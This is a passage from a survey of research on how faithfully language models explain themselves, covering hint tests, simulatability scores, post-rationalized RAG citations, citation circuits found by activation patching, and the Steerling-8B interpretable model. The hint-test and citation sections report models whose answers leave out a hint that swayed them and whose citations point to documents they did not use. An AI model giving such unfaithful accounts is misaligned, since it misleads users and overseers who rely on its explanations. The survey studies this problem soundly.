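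The judge responds to presentation as well as content. Pointing out the most important word in the top sentence almost halved the gain for Llama, although the judge was still shown the whole sentence. The gains also depend on the choice of judge. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the gain from Llama's top sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, while the gain from Llama's reasoning fell only to 17.9.

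The judge may also have lacked the passage. The paper's description of the method includes the passage in the judge's input, but the prompts printed in the appendix contain only the questions, the first answer and the explanation. If the judge worked without the passage, a quoted sentence could help just by supplying facts needed for the second question. Even a randomly chosen sentence added 4.5 points for Llama, but MExGen's choice did much better, so the attribution still seems to carry some useful information.

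Hong and Roth tested the written reasoning more directly by giving the judge one model's reasoning and asking it to predict a different model's answers.

| Model whose answers the judge predicted | Gain from its own reasoning | Gain from another model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 19.0 (Mistral), 22.8 (Qwen) |
| Mistral | 18.4 | 16.3 (Llama), 17.4 (Qwen) |
| Qwen | 22.3 | 20.1 (Llama), 21.8 (Mistral) |

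Another model's reasoning provided between 79% and 98% of the gain. Since Qwen's reasoning can't describe what happens inside Llama, most of the benefit must come from information about the passage and the questions. In one case, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, as any careful reader could have pointed out. The reasoning included this fact, so the judge correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

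The remaining 0.4 to 5.0 points may reflect something specific to each model.

### Reasoning that leaves out a cause

Researchers can also test written reasoning by adding a misleading hint to a question, such as a remark that the answer is probably B. If the model changes its answer to B, they know the hint influenced it, and they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) is one of several studies that use this method.

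*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) applies the test to 12 openly available reasoning models. These models write a "thinking" text before the answer, and users often read only the answer. The study covers 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the model.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases (%) |
|---|---|
| Only in the thinking text | 55.4 |
| Only in the answer | 0.5 |
| In neither | 11.8 |

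That leaves about 32% of cases with an acknowledgement in both. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence about two thirds of the time. The hint was missing from the thinking text in only about one case in eight. The results varied a lot between models and types of hint.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that tests of this kind are becoming less useful. The tests work only when a hint misleads the model, which happens less often as models improve. They are also designed to find failures, so they can't show how much a reader can learn from a typical explanation.

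Mayne and colleagues measured simulatability instead. They gave models short descriptions from seven datasets and asked for a yes-or-no decision and an explanation, for example on whether a patient has heart disease. They then chose a second case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain. Five other language models predicted the decision on the second case, with and without the explanation of the first. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

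$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. In a hypothetical example, if an explanation raised accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain would be 5 of the 20 points available, an NSG of 25%.

Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Explanations from the best models therefore corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

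Poché and colleagues found that language models that predict another model's answers may simply solve the task themselves. Comparing predictions with and without the explanation partly controls for this, because the predictor has the same ability in both conditions. But an explanation could still improve the predictions by making the task easier to solve. Mayne and colleagues checked for this by replacing each explanation with one from a model from a different family that had made the same decision.

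| Family | NSG with own explanation (%) | NSG with another family's explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

A model's own explanation was consistently better than another model's, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. As in Hong and Roth's experiment, an explanation from another model provided most of the benefit.

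In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

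### How far the positive case goes

The two kinds of test are compatible, because an explanation can describe most of a model's criteria well enough to improve predictions and still leave out the hint that decided one particular answer. Mayne and colleagues' result is useful for understanding roughly how a model treats similar cases, but the hint tests matter more for checking whether an improper influence affected a decision, because an average improvement doesn't rule that out. Mayne and colleagues say their measure may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

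Their main results also concern decisions based on a few listed features, so the results may not carry over to questions about a passage. An explanation of a heart-disease decision can include a rule that applies to the next patient, whereas the reason "gravity" answers one question about precipitation may have nothing to do with the next question about the same passage.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that current faithfulness tests don't suit explanations that models write about themselves. A language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and asking for an explanation can change how well it answers. A single mismatch between a model's explanation and its behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

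Mayne and colleagues estimated the size of the first problem for two models. A predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B. The actual figures were 35.6% and 34.9%, so random variation explains only part of the shortfall.

An earlier study, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), found that faithfulness depends heavily on the model and the dataset, and concluded that people cannot trust such explanations in general. The newer results are more encouraging about the average explanation, but they also vary, with NSG averaging 42.8% on diabetes cases and only 6.0% on moral dilemmas.

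### Citations that a model writes itself

A reader can open a cited document and see whether it supports the claim, which makes a citation seem easier to check than an explanation. This check shows only whether the citation is correct. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the document also helped cause the statement. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means finding documents and giving them to a language model with the question.) A model asked for the capital of Germany might produce "Berlin" from memory and then cite a document that happens to agree, which they call post-rationalization. The citation would be correct but unfaithful, and the reader would see the same text as if it were faithful.

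They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer trained to answer with citations. The test has three steps:

1. Have the model answer a question from five documents, with citations.
2. Copy a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a document that the model hadn't cited for it.
3. Run the model again and see whether it now cites that document for the phrase.

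The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when that document was chosen at random, 57% when the model had marked it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues conclude that post-rationalization is common, though they tested only one model on one dataset.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a comparison that the original lacked. They also measured how often the model cites the same document without the added phrase, and subtracted that rate:

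$$\text{effect} = P(\text{cited} \mid \text{phrase added}) - P(\text{cited} \mid \text{no phrase added})$$

The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions. The first two rows count citations for the statement the phrase came from, and the last row counts citations anywhere in the answer.

| Document that received the phrase | Cited with phrase | Cited without phrase | Effect (points) |
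|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited for this statement | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +14.0 |
| From a different question | 40 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +10.8 |
| Already cited for another statement | 58 of 69 | 69 of 69 | −15.9 |

In the last row, the model cited the altered document 84% of the time, but it had cited all of those documents before the change. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the statement itself, the effect became positive again, at 10.6 to 19.7 points across their four datasets. Wallat and colleagues reported 55% for such documents without a comparison of this kind, so their figure may overstate the effect. The overall rates in the two studies aren't comparable either, because the models differ and Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the original phrase appeared again.

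In one of Khan and Bhuyan's examples, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When they added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still there.

Khan and Bhuyan say that about one in seven citations was unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions. That matches two of their three Wikipedia datasets (14.0% and 14.8%), but the rate was 9.1% on the third and 2.9% on a dataset of web documents.

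The test also doesn't quite measure this. An unfaithful citation may stay in place even though the model found the answer in its memory. If the citation moves, it may still be faithful in the narrow causal sense, because the model could have used the added words when it wrote the new answer. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added text doesn't change where the model gets its answer. Still, the results show that four copied words can be enough to redirect a citation to a document that is no real evidence for the claim.

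Training models by rewarding correct answers didn't solve the problem. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search systems that other researchers had trained this way from the same Qwen model. On Natural Questions, the systems followed the added phrase in 12.8% to 14.7% of cases, compared with 14.0% for the original model. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about 7 percentage points, so it may have missed a smaller improvement.

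ContextCite could complement these tests. If removing the cited document hardly lowers the probability of a statement, the model probably didn't need that document, however well it supports the claim. Duplicates would still be a problem, since another document might contain the same fact. Attribute-first generation avoids some of this uncertainty by selecting the evidence before writing the answer.

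### Inside the decision to cite

Tests that change the input show what affects a citation but not how. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examined the internal values of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers asked the model simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, with one document each time, and told it to add the marker [1] only if it used the document. In one run the document contained the answer, and in the other it stated a similar fact about something else.

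They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. If copying a value from the run with the relevant document makes a citation more likely in the other run, that part of the network probably helps to produce citations. They measured the model's preference for an opening bracket over a full stop after the answer, and scored each copied value as

$$\frac{\text{preference after copying} - \text{preference with irrelevant document}}{\text{preference with relevant document} - \text{preference with irrelevant document}}$$

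For example, suppose the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −4 with the irrelevant one. If copying one value raises the preference from −4 to −2, the score is 2/8, or 0.25, because the copied value restores a quarter of the difference.

Citations depend on several parts of the network. An early layer processes the name "Uganda" in the document, and the network carries information from there to the same name in the question. Copying the internal values at the second "Uganda" from one run to the other could switch the citation on or off, although the question's wording was identical in both. Parts of the middle and late layers then add to the effect. Disrupting one attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the effect, but restoring a single head typically brought back only 10% to 30%.

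The values at the answer word, "Kampala", were not among the most important, though Van Dort and Heuss would have expected them to be if the citation depended on how the model produced the answer. They suggest that the model may decide whether to cite largely by matching names, in a process that runs alongside the one that finds the answer.

To check that they had found the right parts of the model, the researchers strengthened or weakened those parts and observed how the model's behavior changed. Strengthening them by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Weakening a more strictly selected set to 60% of normal strength removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. On HotpotQA, where the model had to cite exactly the right documents out of several, strengthening the same parts raised its success rate from 0.1% to 2.4%, but nearly all the citations were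 still wrong or incomplete.

These interventions are good evidence that the parts influence citations. The claim about matching names is less certain because van Dort and Heuss chose irrelevant documents that did not mention Uganda, so the matching name appeared only in relevant documents. If the model also cited a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital, that would be much stronger evidence that it matches names without checking whether the document contains the answer.

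The researchers located the parts using only questions with one sentence pattern. Their measure doesn't distinguish a part that makes the citation more likely from one that only makes the model less likely to end the sentence. Copying values identifies which parts matter, but not which ones pass information to which others, so the order of steps described here is partly a hypothesis.

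## Steerling-8B, a language model trained to be interpretable

The company Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to write text and to express its predictions through named concepts at the same time. Developers trained most of the language models described so far only to write good text, and left explanation for later.

In its release post, *Steerling-8B* (February 2026), Guide Labs presents the model as the first interpretable model that can trace every token it writes to the input, to concepts people understand and to training data. The fullest account is *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper by the company's staff (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). The company has a commercial interest in the results because it also offers a platform built on the model, described in *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026). All the results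 for Steerling-8B below are the company's own, and no independent test seems to have been published.

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 mask tokens, each standing for a missing token, fills in the one it is most confident about, and repeats until the block is full. Most language models instead write from left to right, one token at a time. Steerling-8B learned to fill in missing tokens by predicting ones hidden at random during training.

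### Five conditions for an explanation

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable for a particular kind of attribution if its training makes that attribution meet five conditions.

| Condition | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The quantities shown are part of the computation that produces the output | A QED model outputs links between phrases but doesn't use them to find its answer |
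| Agreement | The scores predict what happens when someone changes the input or a concept | Integrated gradients suggest that changing "documentary" will change the answer, but the answer stays the same |
| Validity | Training covered the kind of change used in the test | A tester replaces a word with a symbol the model has never seen, and the answer changes because the input is strange |
| Interpretation | The name of a quantity describes what it contains | A concept called "sports" also carries information about gender |
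| Coverage | The quantities shown account for enough of the output, and the model reports the rest | Named concepts supply 5% of a score and an unexplained remainder supplies 95% |

Agreement has a precise form. Suppose a change to the input or to a concept alters the logit, here meaning the raw score for an output token, by $\Delta\ell$, and the attribution predicted a change of $\hat{\Delta}\ell$. The condition is

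$$|\Delta\ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \le \xi$$

where $\xi$ is the largest acceptable error. If an explanation says that a concept added 4.5 to a logit, removing the concept should lower the logit by about 4.5.

The first three conditions concern the numbers, and the last two concern what a person will understand from them. The "sports" concept could meet the first three and still mislead, because removing it would change the output exactly as predicted, but a reader wouldn't know that part of the change came from information about gender.

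The definition doesn't specify how much error is acceptable or how much coverage is required, so whether a model qualifies depends partly on where someone sets those limits. It also applies only to the attributions in question. Madsen and colleagues explicitly don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

### How concepts add up to a score

A concept bottleneck is a layer of named concepts between a network and its output. In the original 2020 design, a classifier first estimates concepts such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, then predicts the species from those estimates alone. Steerling-8B's version, placed just before its output, is looser because it also lets through information that no named concept covers.

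At each position in the text, the network computes a vector $h$. The concept layer splits it into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, comes from about 33,700 named concepts. The second, $\hat{u}$, comes from about 101,000 unnamed concepts that the model developed during training. The residual, $\varepsilon$, is what remains. Each named concept $i$ has a learned vector $K_i$ and an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1, and $\hat{k}$ is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its activation. The unnamed concepts work the same way, with vectors $U_j$ and activations $u_j$.

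The last step of the model takes the dot product of this vector with a vector $W_y$ for each possible output token $y$. Because a dot product can be split into parts, the logit is an exact sum:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

At each position, the model uses only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed ones, so an explanation of one token contains at most 160 concepts plus the residual.

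Suppose the model is answering "What causes precipitation to fall?" and has to choose between "gravity" and "wind". The numbers and concept names in this table are invented.

| Source | Activation | Added to "gravity" | Added to "wind" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitation | 0.9 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 |
| Rain and snow | 0.8 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 |
| All unnamed concepts | | 3.2 | 2.6 |
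| Residual | | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Logit | | 9.0 | 6.0 |

"Gravity" wins by 3 points, and the table shows that 4.5 of its points come from the gravitation concept. Without them, and with everything else unchanged, "gravity" would have 4.5 points left and "wind" would win.

### What the residual does to the guarantee

The sum is exact whatever the concepts are, because the program calculates the residual by subtracting the two concept parts from $h$. If the layer had wrongly activated a concept called "cookery" and this had added 2 points to "gravity", the residual would have been −1.5 instead of 0.5, and the logit would still have been 9.0.

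The arithmetic alone therefore doesn't show that the concepts contributed to the output. Whether they did depends on how the model was trained. Madsen and colleagues randomly removed part of the residual during training, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, to keep the model from relying on it too heavily. They also tested a smaller model without a residual, but kept the residual because that model performed worse.

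To measure how much the concepts contribute to a logit, they add the sizes of the named and unnamed contributions and divide by the total size of all three parts. This share averaged 85% after the main training, 88% after a second stage and 89% after training to follow instructions. However, the measure counts the unnamed concepts as explained. In the invented example, it gives 94% for "gravity", although the two named concepts supply only 59%.

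A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the related worry that training the layer to match labelled concepts could make the model look interpretable even if those concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. Whether editing a concept has an effect depends on how the residual is handled. Changing the concept's activation while holding the residual fixed changes the logit by exactly the predicted amount. If the program recalculates the residual after the edit, the two changes cancel and the output stays the same.

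### Pushing the model towards a concept

Steering is a less artificial test of whether concepts affect the output. For each of 72 randomly chosen concepts, Madsen and colleagues added the concept's vector to the network's internal values, starting at an earlier layer, and had a language model judge the resulting text.

| Method | Concept present (0–2) | Text quality (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
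| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Adding the concept's vector | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Adding the vector, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

The vectors clearly have an effect, but before the further training, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers applied the vectors. They associate this problem with less frequent concepts.

The further training included about 400 million tokens labelled word by word. This training rewarded the model for activating whichever concept the program had added and for writing words typical of that concept. The higher score in the last row therefore shows that the model learned to respond to steering, but it is weaker evidence that the same concepts determine the model's ordinary answers.

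### Where the names come from

The concept layer needs training texts with concept labels, and Guide Labs found no existing set of concepts that was broad enough. Its staff built one with a system they call Atlas:

1. A language model tagged 44 million short chunks of text. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. A program grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent ones. A language model named the rest, and merging near-duplicates left about 33,700 concepts.
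3. A smaller model learned to assign these concepts to new text, and labelled 1.5 trillion tokens.

The labels are rough. When a language model rated a sample of them from 1 to 5, the average was 2.94, where 3 means that the concept is moderately present and 2 that it is only weakly present. A label also belongs to a whole chunk, typically 150 tokens or more, and not to particular words. Training therefore asks only that the concept be active somewhere in the chunk. If $k_{c,t}$ is the activation of concept $c$ at token $t$, the model's estimate for the chunk is

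$$1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

The product covers the masked tokens in the chunk. If two of them have an activation of 0.5 and the rest have 0, the result is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The formula does not require those two tokens to be the ones that express the concept.

A human study tested whether the concept names make sense. For each of 100 concepts, the researchers listed words that were unusually common in text with that label. Nine people saw only these words, named the concepts themselves and rated how coherent the lists were. They found a recognizable concept in 55% of cases and marked 17% as incoherent.

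For 34 of the concepts, eight people then rated how well different names fitted the words, without knowing where each name came from.

| Name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Written by Atlas | 3.98 |
| Written by another person | 3.50 |
| Name of a concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| Name of a neighbouring concept in a subject classification | 2.08 |

This is good evidence that the language model wasn't inventing names for meaningless groups of words, though 34 concepts are a small sample of more than 33,000. The study tested the names against labelled text and did not involve Steerling-8B, so a concept with a sensible name could still stand for something else inside the model.

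In a separate, more direct test of the model, the researchers took a sample of concepts and found the output tokens whose scores each concept's vector raises most. A language model then rated how well those tokens fitted the concept's name. The average rating was about 3.8 out of 5 at every stage of training.

### Information hidden inside a concept

The "sports" concept that also carries information about gender is an example of concept leakage. Leakage can happen because training rewards the model mainly for predicting text. An activation can take any value between 0 and 1, so the model could learn to set "American football" to 0.7 or 0.6 depending on something unrelated to football, if that improved its predictions.

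Early in training, the program always replaced the model's activations with the correct labels, which cannot carry such signals. It did this less often over time and stopped during the second stage, since no labels are available when people use the model. After that, only the penalty for predicting the wrong labels discouraged leakage, and the labels are rough.

Another penalty discourages the named and unnamed concepts from carrying the same information. It detects only linear relationships between the two groups and does not test what any single concept contains. None of the paper's four interpretability measures directly tests for leakage.

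The overlap between the two groups also grew during instruction training, the last stage. The measure of overlap, for which lower is better, fell from 1.91 to 1.55 in the second stage, then rose to 2.86 in the last. The paper's text describes the change in the last stage as a decrease, but its table shows an increase. People who ask the model questions will normally use the instruction-trained version.

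### Masking parts of the input

Concept attribution doesn't show which words in a question or passage mattered. For that, Madsen and colleagues define the score of input token $i$ as the drop in the logit when a mask token takes its place:

$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

In the precipitation example, suppose the logit for "gravity" falls from 9.0 to 4.0 when the program masks the word "gravity" in the passage, and stays at 9.0 when it masks "the". The score is then 5 for "gravity" and 0 for "the".

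Ordinary left-to-right language models aren't trained on text with missing words, so when a tester blanks one out, part of the change in the output may be a reaction to the unfamiliar input. Steerling-8B was trained on masked text throughout and learned to treat a mask as missing information. During instruction training, Guide Labs masked tokens in the user's messages as well as in the answers. LLaDA, an earlier diffusion model whose training method Guide Labs adapted, was trained with only the answers masked at this stage.

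This is still a post-hoc procedure, because a program changes the input after the model has answered and measures the effect. The model's training makes this test valid but does not produce the explanation. As with other perturbation tests, an important word can score close to zero if another sentence repeats its information.

In practice, Steerling-8B's explanations use integrated gradients, with the mask token's vector as the baseline, rather than masking whole tokens. Strictly, only the two ends of the path from the baseline to the real word are the kind of input the model was trained on, although Madsen and colleagues say this of every point on the path. The points between the ends are still mixtures of word vectors.

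The system can also search 11 billion chunks of training text for passages similar to an answer. The results may help someone find a source, but they don't show what caused the answer, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the similarity scores are meaningful if they come from the same network that makes the predictions. Their search doesn't meet this condition, because a different model produced the vectors for the training text and a small network translates between the two models' vectors.

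### The cost in accuracy

The main training used 1.2 trillion tokens and took about 21 days on 320 graphics processors, and the second stage added 150 billion tokens. Before the main training, Madsen and colleagues used smaller models to estimate how much the concept layer worsens performance. They trained left-to-right and diffusion models, each with and without the layer, varying the amount of computation by a factor of up to about 1,000. For each amount, they tried several model sizes and compared the best results.

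They conclude that the layer adds a small overhead that doesn't grow with scale. It takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model whose main network has 10 million, but only 4% in Steerling-8B. With ten times the computation, the prediction error of left-to-right models fell by about 13% without the layer and 15% with it. For diffusion models the figures were about 11% and 15%. Madsen and colleagues explain that the large set of concepts held back the smallest models, which made the later improvement look steeper, so they don't treat the larger drops as an advantage.

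Steerling-8B's developers didn't train an 8-billion-parameter model without the concept layer, so the layer's effect on error at that size is extrapolated from smaller models. Results from those models predicted an error of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, fairly close to the actual 2.72.

The paper's most surprising result is that all four measures of interpretability improved with more computation. The forecasts for the full model were less consistent. For the overlap between named and unnamed concepts, the paper highlights that the actual value of 1.55 was better than the 2.16 predicted from computation alone, but a second forecast, based on model size and the amount of training text, had predicted 0.62.

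The next table compares Steerling-8B with models of similar size that were trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. The scores are averages over seven tests for the basic versions and six for the versions that follow instructions.

| Model | Basic version | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
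| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues say that the basic version of Steerling-8B is within about 10% of the other models on average. The six others average 57.8, and Steerling-8B is 6.2 points, or 11%, lower. Among the instruction versions, the others average 45.4 and Steerling-8B is 26% lower.

The models also differ in their training text and methods, so neither gap measures how much performance a model loses by being interpretable. Madsen and colleagues trace some of the early weaknesses to masking too much text and including too little mathematics and code. None of the tests is designed to measure how well a model answers from a given passage.

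### Among other built-in designs

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, sort built-in designs into five families.

| Family | Main idea | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | Give each step a readable mathematical form | Adding up a separate function of each input |
| Concept alignment | Make internal quantities correspond to human concepts | Concept bottlenecks |
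| Representational decomposability | Keep different kinds of information apart | Separate vectors for the meanings of a word |
| Explicit modularization | Divide the work between separate parts | Networks that send each input to a few specialized parts |
| Latent sparsity induction | Train most of the network to stay inactive | A penalty on each active connection |

Steerling-8B fits best in the second family. It also separates named from unnamed concepts, as in the third family, and keeps most concepts inactive, as in the fifth.

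Gao and colleagues count a model's interpretability as built in if its interpretable parts lie on the path to the output, so that changing them changes the output. They include hybrid models, which let other information bypass the named concepts, but say that these trade some of the match between explanation and computation for better performance. In Steerling-8B, the unnamed concepts and the residual bypass the named concepts in this way.

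Designers can also limit the loss in performance by applying a constraint loosely. *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (Diederich, 2025) describes training a small language model, GPT-2, to keep its attention within groups of related words. The best version had a prediction error (perplexity) of 7.87, compared with 7.57 for an unconstrained model. But its attention followed the groups only slightly more closely, scoring 0.194 against the unconstrained model's 0.119. A strictly constrained version scored 0.509, but its prediction error rose to 9.27.

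### What it shows about an answer from a passage

The concept layer sits on top of a large network that nobody can read directly. This network determines which concepts are activated, but the explanation doesn't show how. In reading comprehension, the explanation therefore leaves out how the model compares the question with the passage.

Suppose Steerling-8B read the passage from Chen and Durrett's Super Bowl example and answered with the Champ Bowl's date in August instead of the correct date in February. The concepts behind "August" might be American football and calendar dates, but the same concepts would support "February", so they wouldn't reveal the mistake. The input scores rate each word separately, so they wouldn't show which words the model had matched with each other either.

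An alignment would show the mismatched names directly. With Steerling-8B, a user would have to suspect the confusion and then test it, for example by masking "Champ Bowl" and checking whether the answer changes.

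## Arguments for building transparency in and for explaining afterwards

Most of the general debate over built-in and post-hoc explanations concerns credit scores, medical predictions and court decisions, where the input is usually a table of facts about a person. Only some of these arguments apply as strongly to models that read a passage.

### Must a post-hoc explanation be wrong?

The best-known case for built-in transparency is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin treats an explanation as a second model that copies most of what an opaque model does. If the copy were perfect, she argues, people could use it instead, so an explanation must be wrong about the model somewhere. If it's wrong in a tenth of cases and nobody knows which, users can't trust it in any of them. For high-stakes decisions such as parole, she wants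 models that people can read directly.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe three possibilities when a second model is used to explain the first. The second model may work in the same way as the first, in which case the first was never opaque. Otherwise, the second model is unfaithful to the first, or nobody knows how faithful it is.

Rudin's main example shows that copying a model's outputs is not enough to explain how it works. COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of its predictions that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can make similar predictions to one that doesn't. Rudin would call such results summaries of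 predictions rather than explanations.

The argument works best against second models of this kind, but many post-hoc results don't come from imitating the original model. If deleting a sentence lowers the probability of "gravity" from 0.90 to 0.30, that measurement can be exactly right while the rest of the model stays opaque. It misleads only when a reader takes it to mean more, such as that the model would need the same sentence in a different passage. Someone who does use a second model can run both models on the input being explained and check whether their outputs agree, but can't tell from this whether they agree for the same reason, which is the problem with COMPAS.

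Jacovi and Goldberg share Rudin's premise but would measure how faithful each explanation is, so they differ from her partly on how much error a particular use can tolerate.

Rudin's complaint about incomplete explanations applies more directly to question answering. She shows two heatmaps for a photograph of a dog, one explaining why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a flute. They look almost identical, because they show which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them. For the Super Bowl question, the highlighted words might also be much the same for the February date and the August one. Rudin criticises the habit of showing explanations only for the correct answer, because it hides this problem. TableILP's runner-up graph is one way to avoid hiding it.

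### Is the loss of accuracy a myth?

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate than opaque ones, and gives several examples. Many people defend opaque models because they expect them to be more accurate.

| Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting failures in New York's electrical grid | Several algorithms on the same fixed data | At most 1% apart |
| Predicting arrests in Broward County, Florida | COMPAS, with over 130 factors, and three rules about age, sex and past offences | Similar error rates |
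| Predicting credit default, in a 2018 competition | Readable models and opaque models with explanations | No difference in performance |
| Recognising birds in photographs | A network that compares parts of a picture with typical examples, and the ordinary network it came from | About equally accurate |

The first three tasks mostly use structured data, in which a column such as age means something before any training. A reading-comprehension model has to build useful features from words whose meaning depends on the words around them. Rudin limits her strongest claim to structured data with meaningful features, and she offers no evidence from question answering.

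The bird network is the closest parallel to Chen and Durrett's alignment. It scores how similar a part of the photograph is to, for example, a typical sparrow's head, then adds up the weighted scores. Both share the drawback that a neural network produces the similarities.

The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best available. Rudin also argues that if this set is large, at least one model in it is probably simple enough to read. She presents this as a theory that still needs support. It depends on simple functions being able to approximate some of the accurate models, which nobody has shown for language.

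Results from question answering are mixed. FRESH nearly matched a full-text model on MultiRC, and Chen and Durrett's system gained more on questions with distractors than it lost on ordinary ones. But the information-bottleneck selector fell well behind its competitors on SQuAD, as did the module network on the full DROP dataset. All of these systems contain opaque encoders, as does Steerling-8B, whose developers estimate that its concept layer adds only a small overhead. These systems show that some structure can be added with little loss, but they don't show that a fully readable model could match an opaque one.

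Rudin is right that a loss of accuracy isn't inevitable, but for text someone has to measure it each time. One of her policy proposals would help by requiring organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. For question answering, they should also report coverage.

She also argues that readable models can become more accurate, because people notice mistakes and correct the data. In the electrical-grid project, correcting the data improved performance far more than the choice of algorithm did. Chen and Durrett's entity constraint is a small example from question answering, since they thought of it after reading the alignments. But Mudrakarta and colleagues used integrated gradients to find faults in three models, so developers can learn from post-hoc explanations too.

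### Explainers that disagree

Swamy, Frej and Käser (2023), in *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations*, base their case against explaining models afterwards on disagreement between explanation methods. They cite studies covering more than 50 methods, on data from areas such as criminal justice, health care and education, in which the methods strongly and systematically disagreed about the same models. Some methods also give very different results when rerun with a different random seed. Most users see the output of only one method and don't know that another would have given a different explanation.

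Asking experts to pick the best explanation doesn't establish which one to trust. In the user studies that Swamy and colleagues describe, no method stood out as the most trustworthy, and people tended to prefer explanations that matched what they already believed.

Some disagreement between explanation methods is harmless. Input perturbation, LIME and SHAP gave different scores to the two interchangeable sentences about gravity because they measure different things about the model. This doesn't justify a single method that gives conflicting results when run again, and it is little help to a reader who sees only a number labelled "importance".

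When explanation methods disagree, some may still be right. Ye and colleagues ranked several by how well they predicted a model's behaviour on changed passages. Without such a test, a user has no good reason to choose one method over another.

Swamy and colleagues want neural networks to be readable by design. In InterpretCC, one of their two proposals, a first network chooses a few groups of input features for each case and passes only those to smaller networks. They say this guarantees that the explanation matches the model's behaviour. But InterpretCC is essentially a select-then-predict model, so the guarantee covers only what the smaller networks received, and the choice of groups could itself encode the answer.

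### Computing the prediction from the explanation

A stricter definition tries to say what a built-in explanation must do. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, call an explanation aligned if the model constructs its prediction from it. ("Aligned" here has nothing to do with matching a question to a passage.) They set three conditions:

1. The explanation is part of the model.
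2. It comes immediately before the prediction, with only a simple operation such as addition in between.
3. It refers to features that people can understand.

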